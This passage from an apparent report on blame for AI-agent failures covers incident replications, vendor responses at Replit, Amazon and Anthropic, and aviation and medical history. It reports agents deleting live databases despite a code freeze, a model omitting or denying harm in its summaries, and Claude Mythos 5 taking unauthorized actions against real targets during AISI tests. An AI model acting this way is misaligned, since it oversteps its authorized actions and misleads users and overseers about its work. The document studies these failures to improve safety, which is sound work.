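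An agent breaking an instruction was the main cause in only 7 of the 72 incidents (10%), compared with 40% of the GitHub failures. The difference comes partly from the counting rules, because Wang and colleagues gave each incident a single root cause, while Al Hasan and Biswas allowed several labels. If an agent deletes the wrong database after its user told it to delete nothing, the incident could therefore count as disobedience in one collection and a mix-up in the other.

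### Testing a reported cause

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a causal claim. It states that an agent with a certain task, working in an environment that contains a certain hazard, takes an action that does harm. If the claim is right, harm should be more frequent with the hazard than without it. For any given model, they measure

τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

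where P is the probability of harm and the experimenters put in or take out the hazard themselves. A positive τ supports the report.

Their replication of an incident at the coding company Replit shows how this works.

1. **The claim.** In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The report blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site.
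2. **The rebuilt environment.** A user asks the agent to repair a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's documentation mentions that the tests use the live database, and running them recreates one of its tables. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records.
3. **The matched control.** The task and the freeze stay the same, but the tests use a temporary database.
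4. **The verdict.** When the session ends, a program checks whether the live records are still there. It ignores the agent's own account, which may be wrong.

The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the report, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 repeated sessions. Wang and colleagues also tested two products that people use, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, in three sessions each. Both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither deleted anything.

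Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, five models from four vendors caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% without it. In the 48 replications without an attacker, which are closer to an agent failure like PocketOS, the range was 20% to 31%. Every replication deliberately exposes the agent to a hazard, so these rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

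Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications. That figure is less conclusive than it sounds, because a single harmful session was enough for a replication to count as a success, and some of the successes came from older or weaker models. In the main runs, only 32 of the 108 replications showed a statistically significant difference between the two conditions.

### Why both sides can claim the result

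Someone who blames users can point out that the harm nearly vanished when the hazard was absent. The hazards were mundane, such as a shared database, a live path in a configuration file or a very long inbox. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with only 2% for differences between models. On this reading, any of the five models is safe if the user keeps test data apart from live data, but most are dangerous otherwise.

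But users do not always create the hazards in their environment, and Wang and colleagues do not record who created each one. Replit both sold the agent and hosted the shared database. In another replication, Apple's iCloud had moved files to its servers and left empty placeholders on the user's computer. Codex CLI and Claude Code both copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals in all three of their sessions. The user's only apparent contribution to this hazard was using iCloud.

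The 2% figure is also weaker evidence for vendors than it looks, because it only measures how much these five models differ from one another. All five could lack a safeguard that would prevent most of the harm, and the figure would not reflect it.

Wang and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the replications that each model had failed most often, to find out what would help. They added notes to the output of the agent's tools, changed the user's request or offered a safer way to do the task.

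| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note of equal length that does not mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe method is available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| The user names the safe method | 17–60% |
| A note states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

The last kind of note told the agent, for example, that the tests would drop the live database. It reduced harm for all five models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. Repeating the rule, which many users would try first, had little effect, so telling the agent twice to be careful could have given a user a mostly false sense of safety.

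Whether this makes prevention the vendor's job depends on who could write the warning. The researchers knew the hazard because they had built it. Anthropic cannot know that a particular customer's tests erase a live database, but the maker of a tool sometimes knows the hazards of using it. Railway, for example, knew that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and could have warned any agent about to send the command.

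Confirmation is easier for a vendor to supply, since the system only has to recognize risky types of action. When a simulated user had to approve such actions, none of the five models caused any harm in 27 sessions each. With so few sessions, the true rate of harmful sessions for any one model could still be up to about 12%. The simulated user also approved only what the task called for, whereas a real user who has already approved many requests might well approve the next one without reading it.

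Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without a defense. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without, though the two sets of tasks differed. The main drawback is probably the time confirmation takes from the user, which nobody measured.

These tests undermine the idea that the shared database was the only cause. Removing it prevents the harm, but in the Replit replication, having the agent stop to ask also prevented it. By the same logic, the agent's failure to ask was also a cause. Wang and colleagues call the database a hazard and the confirmation step a defense because the incident report identified the database as the cause. If the report had identified the missing confirmation step instead, they would have used a different control, and the result would probably have been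 just as clear.

Several parties can therefore have caused the same accident, but who could have prevented it cheaply depends, as with PocketOS, on how many accidents a precaution covers. A temporary database protects only one project, while a confirmation step works even if nobody has noticed the hazard. The figures do not settle which party is the least-cost avoider, because the study did not estimate what either precaution would cost.

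### Different failures, different remedies

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause of individual mistakes. They took 208 harmful sessions, stopped each one just before the first harmful step and let the same model choose again five times. They then repeated the test with a single edit, such as a warning or a less urgent request, to see whether the edit at least halved the harm.

In 63 sessions, the user's task had asked for the harmful step or put pressure on the agent to take it. A clearer request might have helped in those cases. In 53 sessions, the agent had never seen the hazard, which a better-informed user or a more cautious agent could have changed. (A session could have more than one cause.) In 42 sessions, the agent could see the hazard and went ahead even after a warning. These sessions most clearly suggest a fault on the model developer's part. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted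 for 22 of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15 and GPT-5.6-luna for none, a difference that would be hidden if people generally blamed users.

Newer models can also cause less harm when the same hazards are present. In 63 replications that Wang and colleagues could run with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models. So model developers can reduce this kind of harm without waiting for users to remove the hazards. The test does not show why Anthropic's newer model was safer, and public blame may have had nothing to do with it.

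### What the records leave out

None of the three collections counts how often people use agents without trouble. In the ROGUE-AI catalog, eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, people may have used them more, or reporters may have become more interested in them.

Session logs can provide the total number of sessions, which incident records lack. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. About 90% led only to lost effort or trust, and 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, or roughly one per 1,900 sessions. That rate is uncertain because a language model graded the damage, and its grades matched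 those of human experts only 64% of the time. It also covers only developers who shared their logs and leaves out failures they did not mention in the chat.

By contrast, about 60% of the failures in the GitHub complaints were of high or critical severity, presumably because few people complain publicly about a small annoyance. Tang and colleagues also found that problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of incidents could therefore rise even as agents get better at each task.

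Users appear less at fault in the logs than many online commenters suggest. The agent failed to follow a clear instruction in 36% of episodes, and the developer's instruction was vague or incomplete in 15%. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 27%, even with access to the conversation.

People who know an incident only from the news have much less information. When Wang and colleagues compared their 253 records with more detailed sources, they corrected 76 and found that two directly contradicted the sources. One described the deletion of a Swedish television season, which the broadcaster attributed to human error.

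Reports also rarely include the user's exact request, the model's version, the system prompt or the conversation before the accident. Twelve replications never reproduced the harm. Seven of those were of deletions or cloud operations, for which the reports describe the final command but little of what led to it. The missing details often matter for blame. For example, the published account may not show whether the user wrote "clean everything up, quickly" or "change nothing without asking".

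The agent's own summary can't be relied on to supply what incident records leave out. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message. A user who trusts that message may not discover the failure for some time, and failures that nobody notices don't get recorded in incident databases.

### Failures that nobody reports

Users who do notice a failure may keep quiet if they expect to be blamed. A founder who saw how people responded to Crane might restore the data and say nothing. No study found so far measures how often this happens with agents, but aviation and medicine have dealt with the same problem for decades.

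In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). In 2001, the Danish parliament made reports confidential and barred the authorities from prosecuting people on the basis of what they reported. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records an increase of more than 75% in flight reports, along with many air traffic events of a kind staff had not reported before.

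The new law also made reporting compulsory, so protection from punishment cannot explain all of the increase in reports. The earlier fall in reports is better evidence, because the main change then was that outsiders could read them. Still, the evidence covers one country with no comparison group, and both accounts come from the Danish authorities that ran the system.

In medicine, most of the evidence is what staff say about why incidents go unreported. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of 110 articles, counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions, including 30 about lawsuits and 24 about blame. Problems with the reporting process had 110 mentions, so tedious forms can also keep staff from reporting. *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to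 incident reporting among nurses*, a survey of 308 nurses in Jordan, found that the main barriers included forgetting to report and fear of blame and discipline.

The fear of reporting errors is sometimes justified. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* describes the case of RaDonda Vaught, an American nurse who promptly reported her own fatal medication error, as her hospital required. The hospital fired her eight days later, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide.

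Most agent users risk much less by reporting a failure than a nurse or a pilot does. Some want publicity because it may get a vendor to help them, as it seems to have done for Crane. But an employee whose agent deletes company data may fear for their job, and a software firm may not want its customers to know about a failure. The pressure to stay silent is probably greatest when the user made an obvious mistake, such as keeping no backup.

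If users don't report failures they expect to be blamed for, public incident collections will contain too few cases in which the user was careless, which makes vendors look worse than they should. The collections will also contain too few failures overall, so agents will look safer than they are. The shortage of reports probably matters more for incentives, because users cannot learn from accidents they never hear about. Vendors lose information too, since a complaint may be the only sign that an agent misread a customer's set-up.

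Confidential reporting on the Danish model would uncover some of these failures but keep them out of the news, so they could not damage a vendor's reputation. Denmark's aviation authority could use secret reports because it had power over the industry. In 2002 it began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Reported incursions in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. A confidential scheme for agents would need someone with similar power over vendors, because people cannot pressure a company over failures they never hear about.

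## How companies responded to agent failures

Once a failure becomes public, the company behind it must decide whether to comment, whom to blame and what to change. These decisions are easier to observe than the costs that may have prompted them, although what a company announces can differ from what it does.

### Who gets an answer

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. Typical incidents involve social media feeds, Tesla crashes and deepfakes, so the findings apply to agents mainly by analogy.

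Since 2023, the database's editors have tried to tag official responses, meaning public statements by the AI system's developer or deployer. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the reports were official responses. One was a blog post by a Microsoft vice president after the company's chatbot Tay posted racist messages. The five responses promised improvement without explaining what the companies had learned or would do differently.

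Other companies commented only when a journalist or regulator asked, and they often blamed a third party or the user. For example, an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The study doesn't count how many vendors blamed users or test whether those vendors changed less afterwards than others did.

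Richards and colleagues found no sign that accountability is more common when there is an identifiable company to hold responsible. Based on their percentages, about 4% of incidents had a tagged response when one organization had both developed and deployed the system, compared with about 15% when the developer and deployer were both unknown. But an unknown developer cannot issue a statement, so the tags in the second group record the reactions of other people, such as victims and lawmakers. The comparison therefore reflects public outcry more than company behavior.

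When people assign blame, they can also overlook companies that could help. When fake nude images of female students circulated at a New Jersey high school, the state committed to drafting a new law and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Richards and colleagues point out that people debating such deepfakes focused on punishing the makers and overlooked the social media companies that let the makers stay anonymous.

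Companies may also respond differently depending on who was harmed. Microsoft responded with a blog post when Tay harmed users, but it opened an official investigation within a month when another of its AI systems harmed an organization. These are only two cases, and the harms were different. The authorities had used their legal powers in three of the seven incidents where users were harmed and the company responsible had a tagged response. Most of the other four responses were insubstantial, though one company temporarily disabled some features.

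Richards and colleagues found no case in which a large technology company responded to a failure in a product that another business had built on its language model, as Cursor is built on Claude. They also found that journalists sometimes stopped blaming the user. Earlier research had found that people usually blame the driver when an automated car crashes, but after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, one report blamed Tesla and noted that it was the third reported crash of its kind. Repeated failures may look less like one person's mistake, although the study doesn't show that Tesla changed anything as a result.

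### Replit accepts the blame

The July 2025 deletion at Replit, which Wang and colleagues later recreated, drew a much more specific response. The customer, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, was testing Replit's coding agent and posting about it as he went. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

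Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use a tool for live systems if it ignored orders and deleted databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and did not blame Lemkin. He announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones. He also announced improvements to the system for restoring data and said Replit was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

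Separating the databases is the most valuable of these changes. It removes the hazard that determined the outcome in Wang and colleagues' replication, and it protects customers whether or not they know what happened to Lemkin. The planning mode helps only customers who remember to use it. This account of the changes comes from Masad's announcement, which doesn't show how fully or quickly Replit made them.

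Replit would have found it hard to blame Lemkin, because he had ordered a code freeze and Replit supplied both the agent and the database. His question was also a direct warning to potential customers, so Masad had a commercial reason to answer it. Lemkin later called the changes "good, important steps". The case fits the idea that public blame makes a vendor improve its product, but after its agent deleted a customer's database, Replit had reason enough to separate development and production databases even without public blame.

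### Amazon blames the user

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. The outage became a major story on 19 February 2026, when the *Financial Times* linked it to Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon uses and sells.

The newspaper's sources said the outage lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes and the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable". The story was at the top of Techmeme, a widely read site that ranks technology news, for seven hours.

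The next day, Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or without one, and that no customers had asked about the interruption. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company had denied only that it affected AWS.

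Amazon has a reasonable argument about the access controls. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's account had broader permissions than expected. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also quotes AWS as saying that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it differently. With narrower permissions, the agent could not have done as much damage. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, said in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

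The permissions made a deletion possible, but if the *Financial Times* account is right, they don't explain why Kiro deleted a working environment, which an experienced engineer with the same access might not have done. TechTarget notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. "User error" is also a vague diagnosis, because the engineer who ran Kiro may not have set the permissions. If the role gave more access than that engineer knew, the case resembles that of Crane's token.

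Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards", but the only one it named was mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer. Unlike Replit's separate databases, peer review also depends on the reviewer paying attention.

The peer review rule applies to Amazon's employees, and Amazon's statement mentions no change to Kiro itself. The rule therefore does not protect an outside customer who gives the agent a role with overly broad permissions. Alexey Grigorev's remedies after Claude Code deleted his database similarly made his own setup safer without changing the agent.

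### More outages, and a different story inside the company

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Amazon's public account differed from internal documents journalists had seen.

According to the *Financial Times*, a document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical systems.

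Amazon again publicly blamed user error. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. But Amazon conceded that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have, which was more than it had admitted about Kiro. It said it had addressed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

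The two accounts do not necessarily conflict. The deleted line referred to a longer period than the week Amazon was discussing, and the draft may have been wrong. But outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon removed the line because it was inaccurate or because it was embarrassing. If Amazon removed it to avoid embarrassment, the prospect of public blame made the company's own record of its failures less useful, much as liability can discourage firms from investigating risks.

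News reports and Amazon also gave different accounts of the remedy. Fortune (2026) reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems that required engineers to document changes and get two reviews before releasing them. Amazon's denial is consistent with the reset if the reviews applied to every change, including those made without AI.

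Amazon had a reason to act even without criticism, because it loses sales when customers cannot check out. A company can also blame users in public while its managers treat the same failures as a problem with its systems. Public statements are therefore a poor guide to what a company has concluded, and studies that classify companies by whom they blame may misjudge how seriously those companies take a failure.

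### Anthropic faults its own model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, agents in its tests of hacking ability took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations outside the tests. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which took them in nine of its 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI published its findings a week later and stated that no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

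Anthropic could have blamed the user, AISI, which had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards that ship with Anthropic's commercial products. AISI accepted that its test design had contributed to the incident, according to The Record. In its first statement, Anthropic did focus on testing, telling Axios that the incident showed why people should discuss more widely how to test such capable agents without causing harm.

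Anthropic soon changed its position and acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behavior, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its containment and monitoring. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what the model's actions showed about its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended.

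Anthropic had already revised its account of some similar incidents in its own testing. When it disclosed three of them on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because a faulty set-up had left the models connected to the internet even though they had been told they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too generous to the models. Its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real did little to stop Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

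Anthropic first found the faulty set-up, which was the easier cause to identify. Establishing the model's contribution took weeks of experiments that an ordinary customer could not have run. If other vendors find causes in the same order, the statements they make soon after an accident will tend to blame the agent's environment, which often means blaming the user, and may be less accurate than later ones.

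Anthropic added tests for these behaviors to its pre-release checks, improved its monitoring and set security requirements for outside testers. It also gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, access to investigate independently. In a simulation of one incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and it reports that this kind of biased reasoning had been declining across its models over time. The incidents and the criticism that followed may therefore have contributed little to the improvement.

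Some responses also reduce outside scrutiny. Pausing external tests prevents more accidents during testing, but those tests are one way to find faults before customers do. eWeek reported that Anthropic kept a later model out of AISI's pre-release testing, which would raise the same concern whatever the company's reasons.

Anthropic was open about this incident but apparently silent in the days after the PocketOS deletion. One possible reason is that AISI is a government institute with complete records of what the model did, while Crane was a small customer of another company's product. That would fit Richards and colleagues' tentative finding that organizations get better answers than individual users. But Anthropic may also have responded differently because trying to attack strangers is more alarming than deleting a customer's data. It also had a policy reason to publicize its findings.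 In its September assessment, Anthropic cites the difficulty of this research as a reason to support a coordinated limit on the pace of AI development.

### Testing the claim against the cases

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Whom the company blamed | How loud the criticism was | What changed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Its own product | A customer's posts and press coverage | Separate databases, better data recovery, a planning mode in development | Announced the same month |
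| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | The user | Widespread coverage two months later | Peer review for access to live systems | Date unknown, announced the day after the press report |
| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | The user, and systems that let the error spread | Press coverage and a comment from Musk | New internal guidance and a reported 90-day reset | Plans for extra checks within about a week |
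| Anthropic's Mythos 5, July 2026 | Security controls and its own model | A government report and press coverage | New tests, more monitoring, some outside tests paused | First measures by the end of August, full assessment in October |

Amazon blamed the user for the Kiro outage but still introduced peer review afterwards. This counts against a simple link between whom people blame and whether a company makes improvements.

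The Kiro outage is consistent with the economic argument because Amazon was the user. Its engineers ran Kiro, its own service failed, and it would bear much of the cost of another outage. In the cost-sharing model, its share of the loss was close to one, regardless of public coverage. Amazon's two roles also help explain its response. As a seller of Kiro, it had a reason to insist that the agent was not at fault, and as the operator of AWS, it had a reason to prevent another outage.

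A better test would be a similar accident at an outside company. Suppose a retailer gave Kiro overly broad permissions and lost its order system for 13 hours. Amazon could again attribute the outage to user error, but the retailer would bear most of the loss and would have to introduce peer review itself. If the claim is right, Amazon would have little reason to change Kiro. None of the four cases tests this prediction.

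The Replit case is the closest to an ordinary vendor-customer relationship. Replit took the blame and changed its product, as the claim predicts when blame falls on the vendor. This section has no comparison case in which a vendor let a customer take the blame and changed nothing. Such cases probably exist, but they are hard to find because vendors don't announce that they ignored a complaint. The reports on the 48,000 deleted files and on Baude's lecture notes mention no response from Anthropic, but that is not good evidence that nothing changed.

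### Why timing is not enough

A change that comes soon after criticism was not necessarily caused by it. In the Kiro case, Amazon disclosed its safeguards a day after the *Financial Times* report but did not say when it had introduced them. It could have done so at any time in the roughly nine weeks between the outage and the report. If it began requiring peer review in December, the publicity explains only why the public heard about the requirement in February.

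An accident can also cause both the criticism and the repair. Replit's engineers learned that their agent could delete a live database at about the same time as Lemkin's readers did, and they might have separated the databases even if he had complained privately. A company may also have been planning a change before the accident. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway said this was true of its improvements.

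Comparing many failures would not solve the problem by itself, because serious failures are more likely to be both criticized and repaired. Suppose a vendor ignores the press and repairs the causes of 80 of its 100 serious failures and 20 of its 100 minor ones. Journalists cover 90 of the serious failures and 10 of the minor ones.

| | Serious | Minor | Total repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the press | 72 of 90 repaired | 2 of 10 repaired | 74 of 100 |
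| Not covered | 8 of 10 repaired | 18 of 90 repaired | 26 of 100 |

The vendor repairs 74% of the failures that the press covers and only 26% of the others, even though coverage has no effect on its decisions. To measure the effect of criticism, researchers would have to compare equally serious failures that attracted different amounts of attention. They would also need to know who bore the losses, since Amazon's case suggests that this can matter more than public criticism.

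Dated internal records would help show whether publicity prompted a particular change. For example, the newspaper report cannot have prompted Amazon's peer review rule if engineers proposed it in December, but publicity would be the likely explanation if they rejected the idea in January and adopted it on 20 February. Vendors rarely publish such records, although a court can order a company to produce them.

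These cases could also understate the effect of criticism. Another vendor might have read about Replit in July 2025 and separated its own databases before anything went wrong. With no accident to explain, it would have had no reason to announce the change, so nobody studying responses to failures would find it.

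## What older industries learned from blaming operators

AI companies have been responding to agent failures for only a few years, too short a time to see how blame affects a product in the long run. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and cars have a much longer record. In all three industries, people first blamed operators and later blamed the design as well. These histories cover the last step in the chain, in which a manufacturer changes its product, but they rarely show which pressure caused the change.

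### The levers that looked alike

During the Second World War, pilots of several American warplanes kept retracting their wheels just after landing, which dropped the aircraft onto the runway. They had meant to retract the flaps, the wing panels that help a plane fly slowly. The term "pilot error" appeared more and more often in accident reports. In 1943, the army asked the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis to find out what was going wrong. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) describes what he did.

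1. **He asked what made the mistake likely.** In the P-47, B-17 and B-25, the wheel and flap controls sat side by side and were nearly identical.
2. **He looked for a plane without the problem.** In the C-47, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never raised the wheels after landing.
3. **He changed the design.** Mechanics attached a small rubber-tired wheel to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

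The second step, the comparison with C-47 crews, gave the strongest evidence in the pilots' favor. If carelessness alone explained the mistake, C-47 crews should have made it too. The comparison resembles the matched controls that Wang and colleagues used for agents, but C-47 crews flew transport missions and may have been under less stress.

Roscoe writes that pilots of the modified planes stopped retracting their wheels after landing. In *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, Walsh (2022) writes that the change "virtually eliminated" the confusion. Neither gives accident counts, and Roscoe relied largely on his own recollections and letters. The pilots weren't blameless, since they did pull the wrong lever, but a piece of rubber was a cheaper and more reliable remedy than telling thousands of them to be careful.

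### Collecting pilots' mistakes

In 1947, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones published a study of 460 errors that pilots had made with aircraft controls. Walsh quotes them as saying that engineers usually dealt with accidents caused by faulty equipment, while the people who selected and trained pilots dealt with pilot error. A finding of pilot error therefore sent the problem to people who could not change the cockpit.

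*Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, an undated newspaper article that appears to describe this study, reports that pilots operated the wrong control in half of the errors and confused the flaps with the wheels in one in eight. The article recommends standard cockpits as well as more training, but its headline mentions only the pilots.

Fitts and Jones's companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 errors in reading instruments. To collect them, they interviewed 100 pilots and received 524 written forms, asking each pilot to describe a mistake he had made or seen. All the reports were anonymous. Thirty-six pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, a mistake that can lead a pilot to fly into the ground at night. The altimeter had three pointers on one dial, and pilots in a hurry misread the smaller ones.

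Many of these pilots were experienced. The first pilot made the error in 125 of the 270 cases, while cadets made it in only 48. Many of the errors would therefore still have happened if the worst pilots had been removed.

The studies are limited as evidence because Fitts and Jones assumed from the start that many "pilot errors" were really due to design, and they had no count of how often pilots used each instrument correctly. *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1949) describes such surveys as a way to find problems that experiments should then examine. Fitts also observes that psychologists had usually accepted whatever engineers built and tried to help people adapt to it.

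*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) found that people using the controls of cars and computers make errors very similar to those of pilots, although the categories for misread instruments applied less well outside aviation. The PocketOS agent made a related mistake when it sent a command that it expected to affect only staging but that deleted production data. Agents differ from pilots, but both are less likely to pick the wrong target if the designer makes the targets hard to confuse.

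### The same mistake thirty years later

Later accidents show that Roscoe goes too far in saying that shape-coded wheel and flap controls became standard worldwide after the war. Time's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes a copilot in a Constellation airliner who had flown many hours in DC-4s. Told to raise the flaps after landing at Shannon, he reached for the lever where a DC-4 has its flap control, but in a Constellation that lever raised the wheels.

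In 1980, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, was still dealing with pilots who retracted the wheels by mistake. Its *Safety Recommendation(s) A-80-56 through -58* (1980) examined every such accident in light aircraft between 1975 and 1978 and found that two models made by Beech stood out.

| Aircraft | Share of comparable aircraft | Share of these accidents |
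|---|---|---|
| Beech Bonanza (one engine) | about 30% | 16 of 24 |
| Beech Baron (two engines) | 16% | 21 of 39 |

By these figures, a Bonanza was almost five times as likely to have this accident as another single-engine plane with retractable wheels, and a Baron was about six times as likely as another light twin. The rates are per aircraft, not per landing, so heavier use could explain part of the difference. The two controls were in the reverse of their positions in most other planes, their knobs felt too similar, and the wheel control had no guard. A horizontal bar also blocked the pilot's view of them.

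The basic panel design was 35 years old. Standards had improved since then, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, still allowed Beech to build new planes with it. The NTSB recommended moving the controls on new planes and fitting guards to many existing ones. The NTSB's summary of its investigation, *Design-Induced Landing Gear Retraction Accidents*, calls the remedies inexpensive.

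Beech began putting the wheel switch in the usual position on Barons and some Bonanzas in 1984, according to the pilots' association AOPA's *Baron Safety Review*. That was four decades after Chapanis had found the cause. Owners of older planes were instead advised to touch nothing while the plane was still rolling after landing. AOPA attributed nearly 80% of Baron accidents between 1982 and 1993 to the pilot, compared with about 68% for similar aircraft. But it also found that Baron pilots were nearly five times as likely to raise or lower the wheels at the wrong time, and it blamed both training and design. A count of "pilot-caused" accidents can therefore include the effects of a badly placed switch.

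### Why investigators distrust "human error"

The chapter *Hindsight Bias* in the textbook *Behind Human Error* reports that people typically attribute more than 70% of critical incidents in large, complex systems to human error. It warns that such figures have encouraged the belief that unreliable people are the main problem. The figures partly reflect where investigators stop looking for causes, since almost every accident involves somebody who could have acted differently.

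Stopping at the operator's error is an old habit. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* begins with the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, who fired his assistant in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later studied the discrepancy and identified systematic causes of imprecise observations, which meant that Maskelyne had blamed his assistant for a problem with the method.

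Hindsight, measured in the experiments described earlier, makes this habit worse. An investigator who knows how an accident ended also knows which warning mattered, but the operator saw it among many others that did not. Woods and Cook use "local rationality" to mean that people usually act sensibly given what they know, want and notice at the time. Dekker argues in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that human error is "not an explanation for failure, but instead demands an explanation". An investigator should therefore ask why the action made sense to the operator.

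For PocketOS, this means asking why Crane left a powerful token in a file. Part of the answer is that Railway's form for creating tokens is confusing, which Railway can change. Blaming the failure on Crane's carelessness would lead only to the advice that he be more careful.

But the same reasoning applies to designers. The engineer who laid out the B-17's cockpit also had limited information and a deadline, so his mistake needs explaining too. An investigator can continue through managers, customers and regulators without finding anyone at fault. The method is good for finding changes that would prevent the next accident, but it gives no basis for deciding where blame should stop.

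### Medical devices: from "user error" to "use error"

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal. In one case in Texas, the operator chose the wrong type of beam and quickly corrected her entry. The software did not fully register the correction, and the machine displayed "Malfunction 54". Such messages were frequent and usually harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed. Users who approve an agent's fiftieth request of the day without reading it are in a similar position.

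The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had earlier assured hospitals that the machine could not overdose a patient. Its first fix after the Texas accidents was to have hospitals disable the key operators used to go back and correct an entry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found this inadequate, and the company eventually added hardware safeguards that worked even if the software failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses the case to show how overconfidence in a design leads people to discount reports of harm.

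In 1995, the engineer William Hyman argued in a trade magazine that the medical device industry should replace the term "user error" with "use error". International standards for medical devices later adopted the new term, defining it as an act or omission that makes a device respond differently from how its manufacturer intended or its user expected. The definition does not assign fault, and according to one standard, the usual cause is a poorly designed interface.

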